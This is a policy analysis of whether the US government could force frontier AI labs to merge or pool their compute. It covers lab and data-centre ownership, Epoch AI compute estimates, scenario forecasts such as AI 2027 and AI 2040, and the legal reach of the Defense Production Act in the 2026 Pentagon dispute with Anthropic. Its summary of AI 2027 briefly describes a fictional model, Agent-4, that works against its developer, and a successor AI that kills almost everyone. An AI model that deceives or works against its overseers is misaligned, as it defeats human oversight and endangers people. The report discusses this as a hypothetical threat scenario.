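# The feasibility of forced mergers and compute pooling among leading US AI companies

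## What consolidation means and who owns the labs and the computers

Frontier labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the AI division of Meta. All of them depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electric power used to train AI models and run them for customers. Several forecasts of advanced AI assume that the US government will one day compel these rivals to merge (a forced merger) or make several owners' compute available to one project (compute pooling), and that it will complete this within months. Consolidation means either of these. Whether the assumption is realistic depends on law and politics, but first on what exactly the government would be combining and who owns it now.

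People often use one word, usually "nationalization", for four different acts. Nationalization in the strict sense transfers a lab's shares or assets to the government, but does not combine the lab with any other. If the government bought every share of Anthropic, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be two organizations with separate models, competing for the same chips. A merger combines the staff, models and management of rival labs in one organization, which either private shareholders or the state could own.

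A transfer of compute changes which project runs on a given set of chips, and it only requires a rental contract. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its rival xAI, and part of the newer Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The deal moved a very large amount of computing power from one frontier lab to another without merging the two companies.

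In the remaining case, the government directs companies that stay separate and in private hands. It does this through contracts, rules, oversight and minority stakes. When such control grows over time, writers call this soft nationalization.

A forecast may depend on only one of these four acts, and some are much harder than others. A national project that is short of computing power needs a transfer of compute, which it could in principle get without owning any shares. A government that fears a reckless race between labs might want a merger, or might get most of what it wants by direction. A merger of labs could bring in surprisingly little hardware, because the labs may not own the computers they use.

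### Who owns the labs

Anthropic is the only one of the five whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and announced the next day that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). Its competitors Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders. Amazon held 14.6% at the listing and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), though none of that stock carries a vote. A company that the founders set up and a trust that elects most of the board hold control, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

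OpenAI is still private, though it filed confidentially for a listing in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In November it reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, but new share sales may have diluted both.

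The other three labs are parts of larger companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent is Alphabet. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has absorbed xAI. Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. Investors cannot buy shares in DeepMind alone, and a government that wanted to take it over would have to take over all of Alphabet or separate the lab from a business with which it shares chips and products.

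Some of the five are also linked by ownership. Google owns part of Anthropic but sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. A merger of these rivals would therefore involve some companies with a stake in both sides.

### Who owns the computers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, which own very large data centres that they rent out or use for their own business. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips, and has since signed with Google and Amazon. Anthropic relies mainly on those same two companies. Its largest site is an Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, and in 2026 it added capacity from SpaceX and CoreWeave.

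Anthropic has begun to reduce this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a scheme called Anthropic Direct, which amounts to setting up its own data centres. Partners will still secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them.

Labs inside larger companies mostly use their parent companies' computers. Before SpaceX took over xAI, it was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *AI Chip Owners* also reports that outside investors co-own some of xAI's data centres and will co-own Hyperion, a site Meta is building. Meta also rents compute from several cloud companies.

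Chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, the largest chip designer, differ in speed, so these fleets are usually compared in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower than an H100, so the roughly 700,000 at the Indiana campus count as about 470,000.

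The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic, so two fleets with the same score can perform quite differently on the same job. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity by the 8-bit measure grew only 2.6-fold. Adding up H100-equivalents across several owners gives the size of a pool on paper but doesn't show that one project could use all of it.

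With that caution, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the most recent estimates for each lab. The last column of the table below shows the central estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Lab | Owner | Who owns the data centres it uses | Compute in use, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, Microsoft and a controlling nonprofit | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
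| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, founders, Amazon, Google and others | Mainly Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave from 2026 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Mainly Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| xAI | SpaceX | Mainly SpaceX, with co-owners at some sites | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

Who owns AI compute differs greatly from who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are not in the table's first column, but any sizeable pooling scheme would have to include them.

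### Why most compute lies outside the labs

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute. It estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and all five labs in the table together probably used less than half.

The world total is based on chip sales. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to get from the factory to a working data centre. About 16 million were running by then if the lag is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. This uncertainty accounts for most of the range in the percentages. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11% of the larger total and 14% of the smaller.

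The evidence behind each lab's figure, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), varies widely in quality. OpenAI's is the strongest. The company disclosed that the data centres it used had 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, calculated how many such chips that much power could run, and converted them to H100-equivalents. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going price of chip time. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first estimate.

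Anthropic's figure starts from OpenAI's claim, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A company's estimate of its competitor is imperfect evidence, and this one looks high given that Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

For Google, Epoch AI starts with the chips the company owns, about 5 million H100-equivalents, and subtracts those not yet running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, its rental business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million. For Meta, Epoch AI guesses that the lab gets about half of the company's working chips, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy".

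The finding appears to hold against the newer table. The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of a world total of 16 million. Assuming a six-month lag before chips are working, the world total would be 12 million and the share 51%, but the lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, which brings the share down to a little under half. A large error in the guesses about those two companies could push it above half. The narrower claim that the three other labs used well under a third is safer.

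Much of the remaining compute is used for ordinary commercial work. Meta and Google run large models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers train their own models, and other firms run models whose weights anyone can download. Image generation, biology and robotics also use some of the compute. Some of the chips are harder to reach under American law because they are abroad. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was on US soil in 2025.

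A government that merged OpenAI and Anthropic would acquire hardly any chips. It would mainly acquire the two labs' contracts to rent computers, which cover perhaps a fifth of the world's working AI compute. To get much more compute than the labs already use, the government would have to displace the cloud companies' other customers or shrink the parent companies' own businesses.

This picture is a year old, and the leading labs' share is probably rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's spending has been tripling annually. Epoch AI's May analysis projects what would happen if the top two labs held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their own each year while the total tripled. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within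 five. Epoch AI calls the projection naive, and growth on that scale would run into the limits of chip production. If the labs' share does grow roughly this way, a merger of two labs in 2029 would combine far more computing power than the same merger today, though the cloud companies might still own most of the machines.

### Five questions for every case

Past takeovers, existing laws and recent government deals all offer evidence on how consolidation might go, and the same five questions apply to each.

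What legal power did the government use, or would it need? The powers to buy, to command production and to seize property are separate, and a statute that grants one may not grant the others.

Consolidating a frontier lab could require the consent of its directors, shareholders, landlords and lenders, as well as Congress and the courts. It also matters whether those who agree are free to refuse.

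The cost of a takeover includes the purchase price, and a government that takes over contracts may also have to pay the bills that come with them.

The time a consolidation takes is best measured from the decision to the day the combined enterprise works, rather than to the announcement. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, if a pool took a year to assemble, its chips' share of world compute would fall to less than a third of what it was when planning began. Building new capacity is also slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American data centre takes about two years to go from approval to running chips.

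A national pool would have to spread work across different companies' chips, roughly as Anthropic already does on a smaller scale with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says the software that makes this possible took "years of significant investment" to build.

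## What AI 2027 and other scenarios assume about consolidation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public forecast of an American AI merger. It is a fictional month-by-month account of the coming years, with footnotes that explain its numbers. To avoid singling out real companies, it invents a leading American one, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent. It places the other American companies three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings in autumn 2027, and the merger happens only in the more hopeful one, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote second and do not recommend as policy.

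### A merger in about a month

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems do most of its research by August 2027, and the White House fears that China could catch up. Officials draft a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead comes under threat. The government would do this under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

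In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The government expands its 2026 contract with OpenBrain and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending it votes six to four to continue, and a successor AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other it votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain retires Agent-4 and trains a more transparent model. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up.

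To protect the lead, the president negotiates with the rival American companies in November. Their leaders want to keep some power and don't trust OpenBrain's safety record. They agree to support the government in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The president then uses the DPA to shut down the top five trailing companies' work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives, including some from the former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the president. By December OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and by February 2028 this advantage has begun to restore its lead.

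In AI 2027, the American merger takes about a month, including negotiation, closure, sale and transfer. A similar consolidation takes much longer in China. The General Secretary starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers come together under DeepCent over the course of a year. The Chinese companies share only ideas at first, because they are busy finishing their existing work. By the end of 2026 they share trained models and split tasks between each other's data centres. It is odd that the American merger is faster, since it has to get past private owners and independent courts.

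### Where the extra compute comes from

Before the merger, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and all American companies together have 70%, which leaves 50% for the other American companies. The merger raises OpenBrain's share to 50% of the world total, so it absorbs 30 percentage points from the others, or three-fifths of their compute. OpenBrain then has two and a half times as much compute as before. Because China has 10%, OpenBrain goes from having twice as much compute as DeepCent to having five times as much.

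The other 20 points stay where they are. According to a footnote, these chips sit in small clusters, serve critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure. The scenario allows for some friction but assumes that the project can easily integrate the 30 points it does take. Whether clusters built by different companies would work together is a separate engineering question.

Some of the numbers in AI 2027 have held up well. The scenario gave OpenBrain 2 gigawatts of power and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, when OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and about 1.7 million. OpenAI's share of the world's working compute was 10% to 15%, further from OpenBrain's 20%, but the scenario's figure is for 2027 and the leading labs have been growing quickly.

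The larger difficulty is where the additional 30 percentage points of the world's compute would come from. On Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI would have had about 38% if it had taken every chip that the other four leading labs were using at the end of 2025. The remaining 12 points needed to reach 50% would have had to come from chips doing other work.

The answer also depends on what counts as a trailing company's compute. If the president sold "most" of Google's compute, the loss would affect its search, advertising and cloud customers as well as DeepMind. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so a sale would require either the owners' consent or an order against them. AI 2027 mentions in a footnote that OpenBrain holds its own 20% in collaboration with a large cloud provider, but it does not describe who owns the trailing companies' computers.

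### The conditions in the footnotes

The merger in AI 2027 depends on conditions that appear only in footnotes. When officials first draft the plan in August, AI 2027 says in a footnote that carrying it out would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resist, but that the government could perhaps buy them off by bringing them in. This happens in November, and according to a second footnote, the leaders' cooperation makes the plan politically and legally possible. They do not sue, they accept token payments for their compute instead of holding out for enormous sums, and they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under its new leadership.

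*AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that a president could force such a merger. In the scenario, the merger depends on five executives agreeing to it. The DPA order comes after the targets have agreed, so no court has to decide whether the statute allows it.

The rival companies' executives have some reason to accept the bargain. Their companies are losing the race, and in July 2027 they lobbied unsuccessfully for rules to slow OpenBrain down. A seat on the committee that directs the most powerful AI in the world may be worth more to them than a company in fifth place. But the token payment would come at the expense of their shareholders, who get no seat. The cloud companies that own the machines, the lenders that financed them, and Congress have no part in the bargain either. An executive can promise not to sue on a company's behalf, but that promise doesn't obviously bind investors who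 have just lost most of their money. This objection is stronger now than it was in April 2025, because Anthropic has since sold shares to the public.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the outcome "a form of soft nationalization". It goes well beyond the usual meaning of that term, because five rival projects close, most of their computing power changes hands, and a committee that includes the president runs what is left.

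The timetable has also slipped. In a July 2026 interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarized for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research. If political developments follow advances in AI, as they do in the scenario, the bargain of November 2027 would move to about 2029.

### Joint ventures and new data centres

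Other writers expect or recommend a national project without relying on a sale of existing compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In *IV. The Project*, he forecasts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

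Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture of cloud companies, labs and government, and does not think literal nationalization is necessary. The companies might work under defense contracts, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the project would build a new trillion-dollar cluster. His model for the merger is the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those commitments are a weak precedent, because the companies kept their independence and their computers.

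Aschenbrenner mainly argues that consolidation is necessary. He says that private labs cannot keep Chinese spies out, that no chief executive should command a decisive weapon, and that competing companies will cut corners on safety. To show that Washington can move suddenly, he cites the Covid pandemic, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. But spending money quickly doesn't show that the government can combine organizations quickly, and his other example went slowly. Einstein's letter warning of an atomic bomb reached Roosevelt in 1939, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner hopes the government will act a couple of years before the critical moment, partly because it will need that time to build "a functioning merged lab". He leaves the details of how this would work for later.

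*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers those details at greater length. The report, written for Gladstone AI, draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris conclude that the Department of Energy would probably have to oversee a national project, but most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run one day to day. Harris and Harris therefore propose a public-private partnership in which the government supervises security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the labs do the technical work.

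They also call for a new data centre, because existing ones contain many Chinese components that Beijing could use for spying or sabotage, and strong security is hard to add to a finished building. If a government consolidates AI companies because it fears Chinese espionage, much of the hardware it seizes from rivals may therefore be unfit for secret work. Replacing the supply chain would take years.

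Money is the other obstacle. The big cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of all federal discretionary spending, and Harris and Harris expect a secure national project to cost significantly more than that each year. They doubt that Congress would pay the whole bill unless AI had already shown itself to be something like a weapon of mass destruction, by which time it would be too late to build securely. Private investors would therefore have to keep paying, in return for a share of the project's profits. In a footnote, they suggest dividing revenue according to the companies' market values when the labs merge. The rival labs' owners would then become partners with a continuing income, rather than receiving token payments as in *AI 2027*, which would make their consent easier to get but the project more expensive.

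*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes centralization and takes no position on how likely it is. Most of the paper concerns safeguards, such as a technical board that Congress would empower to block the training of new models. But a footnote describes how the government could end competition without a merger. It could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to its own project that other companies could no longer train frontier models, even though they remained privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

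### How much a pooled project would gain

Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates the size of such a project. It assumes that the government starts the project, that the project absorbs private compute, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share was 0.8%, which is about $244 billion a year today.

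They estimated the size of the largest possible training run in two ways. First, they calculated that three years of Apollo-level spending on chips, at current prices and normal rates of improvement, would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. They also added the Nvidia hardware already in the United States, worth about $99 billion, to likely purchases of around $230 billion a year, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. They settled on 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which they thought the government could supply from gas plants already planned for 2027.

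The chip count is probably out of date, since at the recent pace of sales American owners are likely to have passed 27 million H100-equivalents during 2026. The estimate for consolidation alone should hold up longer. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American compute under one organization, with no extra spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year.

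The gain in *AI 2027* is smaller because OpenBrain starts with a larger share and leaves some compute behind. Its fleet grows 2.5-fold in a one-time jump, equal to about nine months of growth at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year. If the merger disrupted the leader's own expansion and research for nine months, most of the benefit would be gone, so the forecast depends on the merger being quick as well as legal. Berg and Ho do not estimate how long it would take. They write that their analysis leaves out the major difficulties of obtaining the compute, and do not predict that a national project will happen.

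Pooling compute may not widen the American lead, either. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists several effects that could offset the extra compute. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, and it might prompt China to centralize its own AI work, try harder to steal American models or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. In *AI 2027*, an American merger can't prompt China to centralize because China has already done so. This order makes a merger look more useful than it would be if Washington moved first.

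Forethought also disputes the claim that the economics of AI make a single project inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily to one. Suppose it costs $100 billion to train the best model and the market is worth $250 billion. Two companies could each pay for training, split the market evenly and still profit. Antitrust law also makes a single project less likely. A government worried about national security could get involved through defense contracts or partnerships with several companies. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because it would give too much power to a small group.

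### AI 2040 keeps the companies apart

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, recommends a quite different course. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling their own models, in monitored data centres and under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same pace.

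Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and inspectors from the other country check that it does. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible", whether a few chief executives or one president controlled it. Plan A lets trailing companies catch up by making the leaders publish their research, whereas the merger in *AI 2027* closes the trailing companies' projects. This difference doesn't necessarily mean the forecast has changed, since *AI 2027* describes what might happen and Plan A describes what should.

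Plan A still involves a great deal of compulsion. The governments would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed sites. This is a larger physical operation than the one in *AI 2027*, which leaves a fifth of the world's compute alone because much of it is too hard to gather. But the owners would keep their chips and could still earn money from them, so they would have less to sue over. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

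*AI 2040* gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports a lower range of 3% to 15% for its individual authors, and says they estimate a 48% chance that an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. The same criticism applies to *AI 2027*, which assumes that executives cooperate.

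One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that leaving out a government takeover was the unrealistic part. The reader argued that if voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, candidates will compete to offer the simplest and most dramatic remedy, and seizing the companies is easier to explain than a verification regime. The reader also doubted that a government convinced that superintelligence is dangerous would leave it in private hands.

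### The forecast of soft nationalization

The main rival forecast is that neither a takeover nor a merger is likely, because the government can get what it wants without one. Its proponents developed it partly in answer to Aschenbrenner. They agree with him that American companies lead in AI, that the technology will matter greatly for national security, and that Washington will not give up its military and technological superiority. They also expect the government to take more and more control, but they don't think this will happen all at once through a single project.

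They give three reasons. First, American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI, and since the 1980s they have tended to move work out of government rather than into it. Second, Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars, so buying any of them outright is financially implausible. Taking only their AI labs would be more practical, but the parent companies have built their products and long-term plans around those labs and would fight to keep them. Third, many plans for total nationalization would also have to include Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips, and the proponents see no feasible way for the government to acquire it.

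The government would instead use a series of smaller measures, which the forecast sorts into 13 groups. Some concern management, such as placing officials inside a lab to monitor its work. Others would restrict what a company may develop, whom it may serve or how it uses its compute. Security measures include staff vetting, secrecy rules for research and requirements to protect models against theft, while financial measures include government shareholdings and special taxes on profits. Each measure comes in mild and severe versions, so the government could tighten control as its fears grew, and regulation would gradually become harder to tell apart from nationalization.

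Three hypothetical cases illustrate the range of government control. In the first, foreign governments lure away American researchers with huge salaries in 2027, and the US government takes only a little more control. In the second, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous drones in 2029, and the US government takes more. It nationalizes a company outright only in the third case, set in 2035, and that company is a biotechnology startup whose AI can design targeted viruses. Buying one small firm to stop its research is much easier than merging five of the richest AI developers to speed up theirs.

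History gives the forecast some support. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies have depended on electricity, steel, explosives, computing and the internet, yet the government has remained a customer for all of them, and often not the largest one. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons than electricity, and that the government has never let a private company own a finished nuclear weapon. Neither comparison settles the matter, because AI is a general commercial technology like electricity but might also give one country a decisive military advantage within months.

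The two forecasts differ most over what a frightened government would do. Critics of the soft nationalization view say its proponents reason as if AI were an ordinary industry. They argue that the president and Congress would find ways around the expense and legal difficulties if they came to believe that superintelligence was imminent and might decide the country's fate. Proponents answer that the government could control the labs without owning them, and that even an alarmed government would have to explain what ownership added. They also expect official concern to build over two to five years, during which the government would try milder measures first.

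If AI research speeds up as abruptly as *AI 2027* describes, there may be no time to work through 13 groups of measures, but there would also be very little time to merge six companies. A slower speedup would leave time for a merger, but it would also give the government years in which contracts and rules might make one unnecessary. A rapid merger is most plausible when there is great alarm and the companies' owners are willing, and *AI 2027* assumes both.

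## The Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic and the reach of the Defense Production Act

In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) only after the trailing companies have agreed to cooperate. In February 2026, the US government threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to cooperate. The government never issued the order, so no court has decided how much power the act gives it over an AI company. But the episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of the powers that such forecasts rely on.

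### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon accepted the limits at first. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

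That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. It argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include similar wording. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

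Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The law he cited defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The designation was hard to reconcile with his other threat, a DPA order, which would have treated Claude as essential to the country's defense.

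Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 for the company on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. She treated the DPA threat as evidence that they did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

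In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing military work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' defense work.

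On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360 (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

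Anthropic did not give in to the threat. Hegseth gave it three days, and nine months later the parties were still in court. Anthropic held out even though, as it told the appeals court, cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. This casts doubt on the bargain in *AI 2027*, in which five chief executives give up far more than the two contract terms Anthropic was asked to drop. But those executives receive seats on a powerful committee, and Hegseth offered Amodei nothing comparable.

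The Pentagon could also walk away, because other leading labs had reportedly accepted its terms, at least for unclassified work. A government that thought one lab was indispensable, or wanted to combine several, would have no substitute supplier and would have to find out what the DPA allows. The April decision suggests that a company might struggle to get a court to halt government action early in wartime. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one firm against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, and they left the designation in force. Closing five labs would do much greater and less reversible damage, so a court could rule differently.

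### What the act lets a president order

The DPA has three active titles (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title I contains the power to compel, Title III provides money, and Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which remains the most detailed legal analysis of the threat.

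Priority orders are the most familiar power under Title I. The government places an order for something a company sells, and the company must fill it ahead of its other work. The Pentagon routinely places such orders, including for software. A contractor that receives one must pass the priority on to its own suppliers, so a lab filling a priority order could get computing power ahead of other customers at the cloud companies it rents from.

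The president can also require a company he finds capable of doing the work to accept a contract, even if the company would rather not deal with the government at all.

The allocation power is broader and lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Commerce Department's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future government orders, an allotment caps how much of something a company may use for a given purpose, and a directive requires a company to take or refrain from a particular action. The government used allocation during the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian factories, but it has hardly used the power since.

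Under Title III, the president can use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to induce companies to expand the production of essential goods. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall ordinarily need an act of Congress. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for all DPA work since 2020, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing.

Title VII includes the power to gather information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, which Trump has since rescinded, to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. That precedent makes it difficult for a lab to argue that AI falls outside the act. It does little to justify forcing a lab to hand over a model, because reporting on one is much less of a burden. Title VII also covers voluntary agreements among competitors.

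Before using the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution.

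A president could probably make both findings for AI chips, which are scarce and which the military increasingly needs. The condition may not apply to a pool of rented computing power, because it refers to a "material" and cloud companies sell a service from their own facilities. The government could argue that it may allocate services and facilities without finding that they are scarce. Nobody has tested that argument in court.

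A company may also refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply or makes only for its own use and has never sold. But the regulation that provides these grounds also lets the Commerce Department override them. Wilful disobedience is a crime, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier lab, but the prison term might matter to its executives. Rozenshtein expects a company in this position to comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

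### The lapsed power to requisition

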